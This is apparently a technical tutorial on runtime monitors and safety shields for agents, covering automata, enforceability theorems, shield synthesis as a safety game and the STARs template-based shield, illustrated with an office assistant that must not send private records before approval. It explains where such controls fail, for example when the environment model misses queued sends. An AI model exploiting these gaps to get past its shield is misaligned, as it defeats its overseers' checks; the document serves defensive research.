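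Each set of states is a single state of a deterministic automaton. A Büchi automaton with n states has 2^n such sets, far fewer than the states Safra's construction can need for the whole property. Recognising the good prefixes takes fewer states because they carry no information about the liveness part of the rule.

A Büchi automaton for the earlier rule, "an approval eventually comes, and nothing goes out before it", starts in the state waiting, moves to the accepting state approved at the first a, and has no transition for s from waiting. The trace o o o … violates the rule, but the set of possible states stays {waiting} and never becomes empty. The automaton for the good prefixes therefore recognises only the closure, "no s before the first a".

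If the rule starts as an LTL formula, the automaton can be doubly exponential in the formula's size. One exponential comes from translating the formula into a Büchi automaton and the other from tracking sets of states. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes automaton construction as a bottleneck, especially for business processes, where the specification is typically a large conjunction of rules.

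An alternative method, called progression, rewrites the formula after each letter into whatever remains to be checked. For the read-approve-send rule, the remainder after r is "the original rule, and no s until an a". If the next letter is a, the remainder becomes the original rule again, and if it is s, the remainder becomes "false". These three remainders correspond to the states tainted, clean and violated, but the monitor computes only those that the current run reaches. On formulas without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more benchmarks than the automaton method, which timed out on large formulas. Where both methods succeeded, the automaton was about twice as fast. Running the two in parallel handled about 30% more benchmarks than the automaton alone.

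### Three verdicts, or four if runs end

A monitor that observes an unfinished run gives one of three verdicts: "true" if every continuation obeys the rule, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. For "an approval eventually comes, and nothing goes out before it", the trace a gives "true", s gives "false", and any number of o's gives "unknown". The read-approve-send rule can reach "false" but never "true", because the agent could always read and send later. For "after every r, an a eventually comes", the verdict is always "unknown".

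A property is monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to the verdict "true" or "false". Every safety property is monitorable, because if no continuation of a finite trace leads to a bad prefix, then all of them obey the rule, so the verdict is already "true". But some monitorable properties are not safety properties. For example, "an approval eventually comes" is monitorable because the verdict becomes "true" once an approval occurs, but a shield can't produce an approval by refusing actions.

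If runs end, the trace so far can itself obey or violate the rule, and the monitor can report this as well. Winkler and colleagues use four verdicts:

- permanently satisfied: the trace obeys the rule, and so does every continuation
- currently satisfied: the trace obeys the rule, but some continuation violates it
- currently violated: the trace violates the rule, but some continuation obeys it
- permanently violated: the trace violates the rule, and so does every continuation

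The rule "after every r, an a eventually comes" is currently violated after r and currently satisfied after r a. We find the verdict for each state of a deterministic automaton by checking whether the state is accepting and which other states it can reach. Some LTL formulas are not monitorable over infinite traces, but Winkler and colleagues note that every formula is monitorable over finite ones.

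A formula can mean something different on finite traces than on infinite ones. "Always, eventually a" requires infinitely many a's in an infinite trace, but in a finite trace it only requires the last letter to be a, since otherwise no a would occur at or after the last position. On finite traces, "next" also has a strong version, which requires another event to follow, and a weak version, which is satisfied if the trace has ended. Anyone who copies a formula from a tool for infinite traces into one for finite traces should check that it still expresses the intended rule.

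A shield can use the verdict "currently violated" if the agent needs the shield's permission to finish. For example, if a run ends with a call such as "done", the shield can refuse that call while an approval is outstanding. This rule is a safety property, but it doesn't ensure that the approval ever comes.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider's proof that monitors which can only stop a program enforce only safety properties has three premises:

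1. The monitor judges each run on its own, because it sees only the current one. Policies that compare several runs, such as some limits on information flow, are therefore out of reach.
2. The monitor can't use the future. If a finite run violates the policy, the monitor must reject it even if some continuation would comply, because the program might stop before it gets there. All continuations of a rejected run are therefore rejected too.
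3. The monitor rejects every violating run after finitely many steps.

The third premise implies that every violating run has a finite prefix that the monitor rejects, and the second implies that no continuation of this prefix is acceptable. The policy is therefore a safety property.

The theorem applies to the exact policy that the monitor enforces, which may be stricter than the one its designer wanted. Schneider points out that a monitor for a stricter policy also enforces the original one, but may stop runs that were acceptable. For example, a ban on all reads guarantees that "after every r, an a eventually comes", because there is never an r. Refusing actions can therefore secure some liveness properties if the monitor may also block compliant runs. We have to require transparency to rule out such solutions.

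### What a monitor gains by buffering

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it turns every compliant run into an equivalent one. We use their strictest version, in which "equivalent" means identical. They prove that monitors that can only stop a program can enforce exactly the safety properties that the empty run satisfies and for which a computer can decide whether a finite run complies. The condition on the empty run excludes only the rule that every run violates, since a monitor for that rule would have no acceptable output.

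An edit automaton is a stronger type of monitor that can suppress the program's actions and insert others. It can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had succeeded. Once the whole series is legal, the monitor releases it, much as a database commits a transaction.

This method works for renewal properties. An infinite run obeys a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes obey it, and the monitor can release its buffer at each of those prefixes. Every safety property is a renewal property. So is "after every read r, an approval a eventually comes", if a finite run counts as compliant when no approval is outstanding. An edit automaton enforces this rule by holding back each read, and everything after it, until an approval occurs. If no approval occurs, the read never takes effect.

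Edit automata can enforce only renewal properties, except in a corner case where the rule allows just one way to continue a run. The renewal condition resembles the acceptance condition of a deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes end in an accepting state. "Finitely many reads" has no deterministic Büchi automaton, so it isn't a renewal property and edit automata can't enforce it.

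The prefixes must also be compliant as complete runs, so having a deterministic Büchi automaton is not enough. Suppose a program uses two files and must eventually close each one it opens. Ligatti and colleagues describe a run in which the program always reopens one file before closing the other. The program eventually closes every file it opens, so the run is compliant. But at least one file is open at every moment after the first step, so the monitor can never release its buffer.

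Buffering also requires that the monitor can imitate the effect of an action without performing it. Ligatti and colleagues give the counterexample of an email whose reply the program needs before it can continue. The monitor can't simulate sending this email and determine later whether to send it. Time-dependent actions cause a similar problem, since they may have a different effect when the monitor releases them.

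### Enforcement when actions are irreversible

Many actions of tool-using agents have irreversible effects and produce results that the agent needs for its next step. Ray's preprint therefore studies gates that must decide about each action before it takes effect. His theorem rests on these premises:

- The gate can allow the proposed action, block it or substitute another, but it can't hold it back for later.
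- An action that has taken effect can't be undone.
- The gate decides from the actions that have taken effect so far, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. The answers are always correct.
- The gate is sound, so the actions that take effect obey the rule whatever the agent proposes.
- The gate is transparent at every step.

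By Ray's Theorem 1, a deterministic gate can enforce a non-empty property P exactly when P is a safety property and the gate's type of automaton can recognise P's good prefixes. His automata may have registers and counters. For a finite alphabet and a finite-state gate, the same proof shows that the enforceable properties are exactly the non-empty omega-regular safety properties.

The gate can enforce a safety property P if an automaton recognises P's good prefixes. It runs this automaton and blocks every action that would lead to a bad prefix.

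Conversely, suppose a gate enforces P but P is not closed. Then some trace t lies outside P although every finite prefix of t can be extended to a trace in P. Let the agent propose the letters of t in order. At each step, the history followed by the proposed letter is also the beginning of a compliant run, and transparency requires the gate to allow the letter in that run. The gate has the same information in both cases, so it must allow the letter here too. All of t therefore takes effect, so the gate is not sound.

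The last step needs a correction to Ray's definition of soundness, which only requires that no finite prefix of the resulting trace is bad. By that definition, the gate would still be sound, because the trace t has no bad prefixes, and a gate that allowed every action would enforce every liveness property. The theorem holds if soundness also requires that the resulting trace, when infinite, lies in P.

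The proof also shows that every correct gate contains a recogniser for the good prefixes, because these are exactly the finite sequences it lets through unchanged. Ray shows that random decisions don't extend the class of enforceable properties, and neither does substituting actions. A substitute can still be useful, for instance if it lets the agent complete part of its task where a block would not.

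Ray's Proposition 1 uses the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm" to separate gates from edit automata. Suppose one agent proposes pay, then confirm, then other actions forever. This run is compliant, so the gate must allow the payment. A second agent proposes pay and then only other actions. The gate can't tell the two agents apart at the first step, so it allows this payment too. It must also allow each later action, because a confirm could still follow. No confirm ever comes, so the second run breaks the rule.

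An edit automaton would hold the payment back until the agent proposed the confirm. This works if the confirm is a separate action by the same agent. If the confirm is a receipt from the payee, it can't arrive before the payment does, and the automaton would wait forever. A designer who controls the workflow can avoid this by requiring the confirm first. "No pay before a confirm" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by refusing the payment.

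### Is doing nothing always safe?

In Ray's model, blocking an action is safe by definition. Ray treats a block as an action without external effects and deletes such actions from the trace before checking it against the rule, so a trace that was a good prefix before the block is still one afterwards. This definition suits the read-approve-send rule, because an agent that doesn't send anything can't leak a record, but it doesn't suit rules that can be broken by the passage of time or by someone else's action.

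A policy that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource is a safety property, but as Schneider noted, a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the program, because the seconds continue to pass. If the policy counts the program's own steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because stopping the program also stops the count.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, make this precise by dividing actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. They compare two policies:

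- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After every request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

Both are safety properties. A monitor can enforce the first by refusing logins until enough ticks have passed. It can't enforce the second, because it can't refuse a tick. A request followed by three ticks is still compliant, so the monitor has to accept it, but the policy is broken if a fourth tick comes before the delivery.

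Basin and colleagues generalise the definition of safety to account for actions that a monitor cannot refuse. They require that a violation become irreparable only at an action the monitor can refuse. If the monitor can refuse every action, this condition has no effect. Deciding whether a monitor can enforce a policy given as a regular language is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. For policies given as context-free languages, the problem is undecidable.

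The read-approve-send rule satisfies the stricter definition, because only an s can break it and the agent needs the shield's permission to send. This holds only if the labelling function records the s while the shield can still refuse it. Suppose the agent schedules an email for the next morning, reads a private record and does nothing else. If the s is recorded when the mail server sends the email, the shield can no longer refuse it. If the s is recorded when the agent schedules the email, the shield can refuse it, but the email then counts as sent before the read. This is acceptable only if the agent can't edit the email after scheduling it. If the s can't be recorded while the shield controls it, the shield has to refuse something earlier, such as the read, which requires identifying in advance the states from which it can't prevent a violation.

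## How is a shield computed from a safety specification?

A shield has to keep the run out of every state from which the environment can force a violation. Blocking only the agent actions that would immediately violate the specification may be too late, because the shield can't block the environment's moves. An algorithm can find the states to avoid in advance by treating the run as a game between the agent and its environment.

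### When the environment makes the last move

Suppose the office assistant can turn automatic forwarding on or off. While forwarding is on, the mail server can send the assistant's files to an outside address, and the assistant doesn't control when. After each of the assistant's actions, the environment takes a turn, in which it can do nothing, give an approval or, if forwarding is on, trigger a send. This send counts as s, and the read-approve-send rule stays the same.

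If the agent reads a record while forwarding is on, the trace ends in r, which is still a good prefix. The server may then send the record out before the agent acts again. A shield that blocks only the agent's own uncleared sends would allow the read and then could not block the server's send. The same can happen if the agent reads a record with forwarding off and then switches forwarding on.

The rule's automaton is in the state tainted after every uncleared read, whether forwarding is on or off. To detect the danger, the shield must also track the forwarding setting, so it needs separate letters for switching forwarding on and off, although the rule treats both like o.

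### The algorithm

1. Build the deterministic automaton that recognises the rule's good prefixes.
2. Write a finite model of the environment, which is an automaton whose state determines the moves the environment can make. The model for the forwarding example has two states, on and off.
3. Take the product of the two automata. Each state of the product is a pair of states, and each letter updates both parts.
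4. Treat the product as a two-player game. In each round, the environment makes a move that the model permits, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the run never violates the rule.
5. Mark every product state in which the rule is violated.
6. Mark every state in which the environment has a move after which all the agent's possible actions lead to marked states. Repeat this step until it adds no more states.
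7. Allow an action exactly when it leads to an unmarked state.

The unmarked states are the winning region, the states from which the agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does. In symbols, let δ(q, e, x) be the state that follows q when the environment makes move e and the agent then does x. Let M₀ be the set of violated states, which the run can never leave, and let

M_(i+1) = M_i ∪ {q : for some e, δ(q, e, x) ∈ M_i for every x}.

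These sets can only grow, and there are finitely many states, so the sets eventually stop changing. The winning region W contains every state outside the final set. If the start state is not in W, no shield can enforce the rule in this model. Koenighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements in that case, if possible.

The marking takes time linear in the size of the game (its states plus its transitions) because a program can do it by processing each transition at most once. For each state and each move by the environment, the program counts the agent's actions that still lead to unmarked states. When it marks a state, it follows the transitions into that state backwards and lowers the corresponding counts by one. If a count reaches zero, the environment has a winning move in the state that count belongs to, so the program marks that state too.

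The game may be large, however. Ten rules with three states each can have a product with 3^10 = 59,049 states, before we include the environment. Leaving out details that don't affect safety helps keep the model small. For a delivery drone, Koenighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the drone's destination as examples of such details.

### Solving the forwarding example

The rule has three states and the environment model has two, so the product has six. Merging the two in which the rule is violated leaves five. Each state describes the situation just after the agent has acted, when it is the environment's turn.

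The algorithm first marks the violated state. It then marks "tainted, on", because the environment can trigger a send there. It marks no others, because in each of the other three states the agent can answer any move by the environment with o and stay among the unmarked states. The winning region is therefore "clean, off", "clean, on" and "tainted, off".

The next table shows what the shield does with each proposed action. The state on the left already includes the environment's latest move.

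| State | read | send | switch on | switch off | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean, off | tainted, off | clean, off | clean, on | clean, off | clean, off |
| clean, on | blocked | clean, on | clean, on | clean, off | clean, on |
| tainted, off | tainted, off | blocked | blocked | tainted, off | tainted, off |

Of the three blocked actions, only the send would itself break the rule. The shield blocks the other two, reading while forwarding is on and switching forwarding on while tainted, because both lead to the state "tainted, on". The agent can still do its work by switching forwarding off, reading the record, obtaining an approval and then switching forwarding on again.

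If the environment did nothing in "tainted, on", the agent could still switch forwarding off in time. Koenighofer and colleagues let the agent move first in each round, so under their convention "tainted, on" belongs to the winning region. The shield still blocks the same actions, because the environment could follow either of the two actions that lead to "tainted, on" with a send.

This shield isn't transparent in the sense of the previous section, because it blocks a read while forwarding is on even in runs where the server would never have sent anything. Any sound shield must do this, since it can't determine at the time of the read whether the server will later send the record out. Designers therefore replace transparency with maximal permissiveness for rules that the environment can help to break. A maximally permissive shield allows every action that any correct shield could allow.

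### Why no correct shield can allow more

The shield always has an action to allow. Whatever move the environment makes in a winning state, at least one action leads to a winning state, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked the state where the move was made. The run therefore stays in the winning region, which contains no violated state.

Suppose another shield allows an action that leads to a marked state, and that this state first appears in M_i. The environment then has a move after which every action leads to a state in M_(i−1). It can keep making such moves until it reaches a violated state, within i rounds, whatever the agent and the shield do. The other shield is therefore incorrect, so the computed shield is maximally permissive.

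Alshiekh and colleagues prove a similar result for environments that behave randomly. For every action their shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the model and the run so far, and where allowing the action would create a positive probability of a later violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield is therefore the least restrictive one that works in every environment fitting the model. A shield designed for one environment might allow more actions.

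### Planning several steps ahead

In the forwarding example, the algorithm marks only one state besides the violated one. It often needs more rounds for physical systems. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a drone that flies between buildings in a wind that can push it diagonally. The algorithm first marks the cells from which the wind can force a crash in one step, then those from which it can force a crash in two steps, and then in three.

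Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The automaton for the rule has six states, and the model of the tank has one state for each litre. The game has 602 states, including one extra state for violations and one for behaviour outside the model.

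The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and up to six litres could flow in while none flowed out. When the level is too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least four litres. Doing nothing is not always safe here, so the shield has to be able to replace the agent's action with another.

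### Pre-shields, post-shields and learning

A pre-shield lists the safe actions before the agent chooses, while a post-shield replaces unsafe choices. Both use the same winning region, but they affect a learning agent differently.

With a pre-shield, the agent learns to choose only among safe actions. Several common learning algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimization and Deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A pre-shield can be difficult to integrate with an algorithm that has no such version.

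A post-shield is easier to attach, and it also works for an agent whose training is already finished. During training, however, it can blur the connection between actions and rewards. Suppose the agent proposes x, the shield executes y instead, and the environment returns a reward for y. Alshiekh and colleagues credit y with this reward and consider two ways to treat x:

- The agent receives a penalty for x. It learns to avoid x, but its final policy may still contain unsafe actions.
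- The agent credits x with the reward for y. It then has no reason to stop proposing x, because the shield always replaces it.

In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the executed action. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. This overrides the agent's preferences less and lets the agent learn about several actions in one step.

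Learning algorithms that are guaranteed to converge to a best policy keep this guarantee under a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another environment of the same mathematical type. The proof requires that the rule the shield uses to choose replacements doesn't change over time. In general, the agent must also be able to observe the shield's state. An office assistant that couldn't observe whether the shield was in the clean or tainted state couldn't tell why the same send was sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked.

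Shields often speed up learning, since the agent spends no time exploring unsafe behaviour. They can also slow it down, because experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent generalise.

The 2017 journal version of *Shield Synthesis* uses pre-shields for human operators and adds explanations of why an action is unsafe. Each explanation gives a minimal set of rules and signals that makes the action unsafe, and then shows how the environment could force a violation. If the action is reading a record while forwarding is on, the explanation would be that the mail server can send the record before anyone approves it.

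### How long should a correction last?

A post-shield for a hardware controller has to replace a wrong output, not just block it. One correction may make further corrections necessary, so the choice of replacement matters. For example, a traffic-light controller for two roads outputs GR when the first road has green and the second has red. The rule forbids GG and forbids changing between GR and RG without passing through RR. The next table shows how two shields correct the same faulty controller.

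| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | RR | GG | GR | GR | RR |
| Shield A | RR | RG | RR | GR | RR |
| Shield B | RR | RR | GR | GR | RR |

Shield A replaces GG with RG, so it can't let through the GR that follows and has to correct the controller again. Shield B replaces GG with RR and returns control after one step.

An output is wrong if it takes the run out of the winning region. A shield is k-stabilising if, after any wrong output, it deviates from the controller for at most k steps in a row, including the step of the wrong output. This must hold whatever the controller and environment do next. Shield B is 1-stabilising.

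The algorithm for computing such a shield has to allow for every correct output the controller might have been meant to give. After a wrong output, the shield therefore tracks all the states a correct output could have led to, and narrows them down as later outputs arrive. A second game then ensures that every period of deviation ends. Tracking sets of states makes the computation exponential in the number of states of the rule, but the controller's complexity doesn't affect it.

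For some rules, no k is large enough. Suppose a controller must output A forever or B forever, and its first output is neither. The shield must replace it with A or B, and the controller may output the other one from then on. A single error can therefore force the shield to deviate from the controller forever.

An admissible shield guarantees the smallest possible bound on the deviation wherever a bound is possible. Where no bound is possible, it chooses a correction that leads to the quickest possible recovery if the controller's later outputs happen to allow it. It enforces the safety rule in both cases.

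### The experiments of 2015, 2017 and 2018

The 2015 version of *Shield Synthesis* tested 1-stabilising shields on hardware with planted bugs. The first test used a traffic-light controller whose rule also required red on both roads when an emergency vehicle approached. The tool computed the shield in a fraction of a second. In a test run that triggered both bugs, the shield corrected each error and changed the controller's output only in the steps where the errors occurred.

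The second test used an arbiter, a component that controls access to a shared data bus. Because of a planted counting bug, the arbiter started a new transfer while the previous one was still running. The shield suppressed the start, but the arbiter then behaved as if the transfer had begun and waited for it to finish. The two were back in sync only after this wait. Language-model agents could have a similar problem if a post-shield replaced their actions without reporting the change to them.

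The tool also found shields for six of the nine combinations of bus arbiter rules it was tested on. The table shows five of the combinations, with the number of states in each combined rule. The 2017 times, like those from 2015, are for shields that stop limiting how long they deviate if a second error occurs during recovery.

| Rules combined | States | 2015 result | 2017 result |
|---|---|---|---|
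| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 2-stabilising, 65 s | 2-stabilising, 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 2-stabilising, 242 s | 2-stabilising, 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | none after 3,600 s | admissible, 45 s |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | none after 3,600 s | admissible, 98 s |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | none after 3,600 s | admissible, 432 s |

The 2017 version found that no k-stabilising shield exists for the three combinations that failed. The 2015 version had linked these failures to the number of states and signals. Its tool tried k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so more time would not have helped.

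Both versions also tested ten common patterns of temporal-logic rules, with deadlines in place of "eventually". The number of states was a poor guide to how long a shield took to compute. One pattern had 259 states and took 33 seconds, while another had 18 states and took 377 seconds. For the second pattern, after an error there are many possibilities for what the controller should have done, and the shield has to track them all. With a shorter deadline, this pattern took 5.4 seconds, or 168 seconds if the shield also had to recover from repeated errors.

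In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on learning agents in simulations. The tasks were two grid worlds for a robot, a car that drives around a block, the water tank and a game similar to Pac-Man. A desktop computer needed less than seven seconds to compute each shield.

In the smaller grid world, unshielded agents received penalties for crashes, while the shielded agent received none and tended to learn faster. In the larger one, which had a moving obstacle, the only version that found the best path had a shield, ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for corrected actions. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, but the shielded car never crashed. For the water tank, both shielded and unshielded agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. The shielded Pac-Man agent cleared the maze from the first episode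 on.

These results show that shields can make learning both safer and faster, but the tasks were small, and in the grid worlds the shield had an exact model. According to a survey by Koenighofer and colleagues, the best methods could handle environments with billions of states by 2024. Researchers had moved on to computer games first, and only recently to robotics and autonomous driving. The survey also compares shielded and unshielded agents again, this time with a drone that must avoid a second, hostile drone. Over five training runs, the agent with a pre-shield never collided and learned in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many violations. Realistic models can still be too large, so the amount of computation a shield requires remains an active research topic.

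### What if the model of the environment is wrong?

The main objection to such shields is that their guarantee depends on the accuracy of the environment model. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield doesn't stop the agent from entering it. Suppose the model ignores the fact that messages already in the mail server's queue still go out after forwarding is switched off. The agent could switch forwarding off and read a record, and a queued message could then go out, violating the rule even though the shield correctly followed its table.

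The usual reply is that the model only has to over-approximate the environment, meaning it includes every move the real environment can make and possibly others. Every real run is then also a run of the model, so a shield that prevents all violations in the model prevents all real ones. The extra moves can only enlarge the set of marked states, so a coarser model can make the shield block more.

For the forwarding example, we can compare three models. Under all of them, the shield also blocks the agent's own uncleared sends.

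| When the model lets the server send | What else the shield blocks |
|---|---|
| only while forwarding is on | reads while forwarding is on, and switching it on while tainted |
| at any time after forwarding has first been on | all reads after that, and switching it on while tainted |
| at any time | all reads |

The second model covers the queued messages and still lets the agent read records if it has never switched forwarding on. The third is the safest choice if nobody knows how the server behaves, but it makes the agent useless for any task involving private records. The reply therefore works only if someone knows enough about the environment to rule out some of its moves.

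Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. They seem to be right, because whether an action is safe depends on what can happen after it. Some rules require stronger assumptions than others. For the original read-approve-send rule, the model only has to rule out sends that bypass the shield, and can allow people to give or refuse approvals in any pattern. For a car or a water tank, the model also has to bound the system's physical behaviour.

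A shield tracks its model's state, so it can sometimes detect that the model is wrong when the environment makes a move the model excludes. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, such a move counts as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. This does not affect the proof, which only covers environments that fit the model, but in practice it is better to give the shield a fallback. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest braking or landing when a run leaves the winning region, and an office assistant could switch off forwarding and alert a human.

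## Can a shield make an agent eventually do something?

A shield can enforce some liveness properties if it may change the agent's choices and can trigger the required action itself. Such a shield loses transparency, because it sometimes overrides an agent that would have satisfied the property anyway. Liveness properties also have no single least restrictive shield, so the designer has to decide how soon the shield should step in.

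### Why no maximally permissive shield exists

Suppose the office assistant has read a record and must eventually erase it. At each step it can erase the record (e) or do something else (o). For every n, there is a correct shield that lets the assistant choose for n − 1 steps and then forces e at step n if the record still exists.

A maximally permissive shield would allow o at step 1, because the shield with n = 2 does. It would allow another o at step 2, because the shield with n = 3 does, and so on for every step. It would therefore allow the trace o o o …, in which the assistant never erases the record. Allowing that trace makes the shield incorrect, so no correct shield is maximally permissive.

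The problem affects every rule that isn't a safety property of the game. A shield decides step by step, so if it allows every finite prefix of a trace, it allows the whole trace. The traces it allows therefore form a closed set, but the set of traces that contain an e is not closed. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proves that if a game has a most permissive winning strategy, the game is essentially a safety game and the strategy is to stay in the winning region.

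A designer can reach weaker goals. Bernet and colleagues compute a strategy that allows every behaviour that any memoryless winning strategy allows. A memoryless strategy chooses based only on the current state of the game. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) instead compares strategies by the average number or weight of the transitions they block.

A shield could also toss a coin at each step and require e if it lands heads. Every finite delay then has a positive probability, but the assistant erases the record with probability 1, so the shield satisfies the rule almost surely. It does not satisfy the rule surely, meaning in every run, because the trace o o o … is still possible.

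### Parity objectives

To compute a shield for an arbitrary omega-regular rule, we first put the rule into a standard form called a parity objective. Each state of the game gets a number, or colour, and the highest colour that keeps recurring must be even. Parity automata use the same test. In the table, "holding" means the assistant has a record it hasn't erased, and "empty" means it has none.

| Rule | Colours |
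|---|---|
| Every read is eventually followed by an erase | holding 1, empty 2 |
| The assistant reads only finitely often | after a read 1, otherwise 0 |
| If the assistant reads forever, audits also continue forever | after an audit 2, after a read 1, otherwise 0 |
| Read-approve-send | clean 0, tainted 0, violated 1 |

In the first row, a run that stays in "holding" forever has 1 as its highest recurring colour and breaks the rule. A run that keeps returning to "empty" has 2 as its highest recurring colour and obeys the rule. Objectives that use only colours 1 and 2 are Büchi objectives, and colour 2 marks the accepting states. The last row shows that parity objectives include safety properties, because a run can never leave the violated state.

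### Strategy templates

A winning strategy for a parity game says what to do in each situation, which is more than a shield needs to prescribe. In *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) compute a template that describes infinitely many winning strategies at once. It puts three kinds of conditions on the agent's actions in particular states:

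- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- The agent must eventually stop taking a co-live action.
- A live-group is a set of actions. If the run visits the states where these actions are available infinitely often, the agent must take actions from the group infinitely often.

Suppose the assistant must eventually erase every record and must not send anything while it holds one. Sending in the "holding" state is then unsafe, and erasing there forms a live-group. If the organisation also wants the assistant to eventually stop reading records, reading becomes co-live.

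A template is a condition on infinite runs, so it can allow any finite delay while ruling out an infinite one. It specifies which actions the agent has to keep taking, but not when.

Even so, a template can leave out some winning strategies. Suppose the assistant can erase a record itself or ask a clerk, who may or may not do it. The assistant can win by asking the clerk first and erasing the record only if the clerk hasn't. If the clerk always does it, the assistant never uses its own erase action, so the run obeys the rule but violates a template whose live-group contains only that action. Anand and colleagues give an abstract game with the same structure. For safety games, by contrast, the template is maximally permissive.

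In the worst case, computing a template takes time exponential in the number of colours, the same as solving the game with a standard algorithm. The template is always conflict-free: every state has at least one action that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and wherever a live-group applies, at least one such action belongs to the group.

Templates for separate rules can conflict when a designer combines them. Suppose the legal department adds a rule that the assistant must eventually stop erasing. Erasing in "holding" is then both live and co-live. The algorithm resolves the conflict by requiring the run to visit "holding" only finitely often, so the assistant has to stop reading. This method can miss solutions, but it found the full winning region in all 1,400 benchmark games in the 2023 paper.

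### How STARs changes the agent's choices

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, turn templates into a post-shield for trained agents. STARs stands for "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields". The agent must have a policy that gives a probability to each available action, as many reinforcement-learning agents do. Before deployment, an algorithm computes a template for the rule from the graph of possible transitions. At each step, the shield then does the following:

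1. It takes the policy's probabilities for the current state and sets those of unsafe actions to zero.
2. For each co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the agent has already taken that action in this state.
3. For each action in a live-group, it adds γ times the number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took an action from the group.
4. It replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
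5. It sets every probability that is no higher than a threshold θ to zero, rescales again and draws the action at random.

The enforcement parameter γ controls how fast the pressure grows. Suppose that in "holding" the policy erases with probability 0.1 and continues other work with probability 0.9, and that the threshold θ is 0.05. After n missed opportunities to erase, the shield gives erasing probability (0.1 + γn)/(1 + γn) and other work probability 0.9/(1 + γn). The probability of other work falls to θ when γn reaches 17, and from then on the shield allows only erasing.

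| γ | Probability of erasing at first | After 1 miss | After 10 misses | Misses until the shield forces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 11% | 18% | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 55% | 170 |
| 1 | 10% | 55% | 92% | 17 |

The assistant usually erases long before the last column applies. With γ = 0.1, it erases within four opportunities 62% of the time, compared with 34% without a shield. Once it erases, the count resets to zero and the policy returns to its original probabilities.

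The counts for co-live actions never return to zero. With γ = 0.1, the assistant can take a co-live action at most ten times in any one state, because subtracting 0.1 ten times reduces even a probability of 1 to zero.

An operator can change γ during a run. For example, a robot could have a low γ while its battery is full and a high one when it urgently needs to reach a charging station. The operator can also add rules or remove broken actions without retraining the agent. The guarantee still holds if, at the time of the change, the run is in the winning region of all the rules combined.

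### What the theorems guarantee

By the correctness theorem, every run from the winning region satisfies the objective, either surely or almost surely. The template gives sure satisfaction if its algorithm treats random events in the environment as moves by an opponent, and almost-sure satisfaction if it leaves them random. Both versions require a finite model with a correct transition graph, but not the transition probabilities or the agent's rewards. The policy must also give every action a positive probability. If it doesn't, the designer can add a small amount to each probability.

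Minimal interference is harder to define than for safety, because no finite run shows that an intervention was necessary. Anand and colleagues prove three results:

- For any length l and any margin ε, some choice of γ and θ keeps the probability of every good prefix of length l from falling by more than ε.
- If the template contains only live-groups, some choice keeps the long-run average cost of the shield's changes below any given level. Unsafe and co-live actions have to be excluded because the policy may rely on an action that the shield must permanently remove.
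- If every state is in the winning region, some choice brings the discounted reward, which counts early rewards more, within ε of the original. For the long-run average reward, the agent must also be able to alternate forever between earning reward and satisfying the rule.

The extra condition for average rewards excludes cases such as a robot whose charging station is behind a one-way door. If the robot visited the station even once, however late, it would lose all the reward it could have earned by staying outside.

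All three results show that suitable parameters exist, and in the first result they depend on l. Some values of γ hardly affect the first thousand steps because the shield applies its pressure later. In the office example, reducing γ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the maximum number of missed opportunities from 170 to 1,700. The same γ can't give both very little interference and very early action.

In a model where average rewards are safe from large losses, a policy that gives every action a positive probability satisfies the objective almost surely without a shield. It eventually reaches every state, but may visit the required ones very rarely. The practical benefit of STARs in such models is therefore to make the agent visit those states more often. With suitable parameters, the sure version can guarantee visits as often as once every |Q| steps, where |Q| is the number of states.

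### The experiments with STARs

The first experiment used 383 randomly generated grid worlds, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. A robot had learned to maximise its average reward, and the shield had to make it visit a target region infinitely often. Each test ran for 100,000 steps. Raising γ made the robot visit the target more often and reduced its reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards. At similar reward, STARs produced many more visits than a simple alternative that made the robot's actions more random. The alternative could not raise the frequency of visits beyond a very low level.

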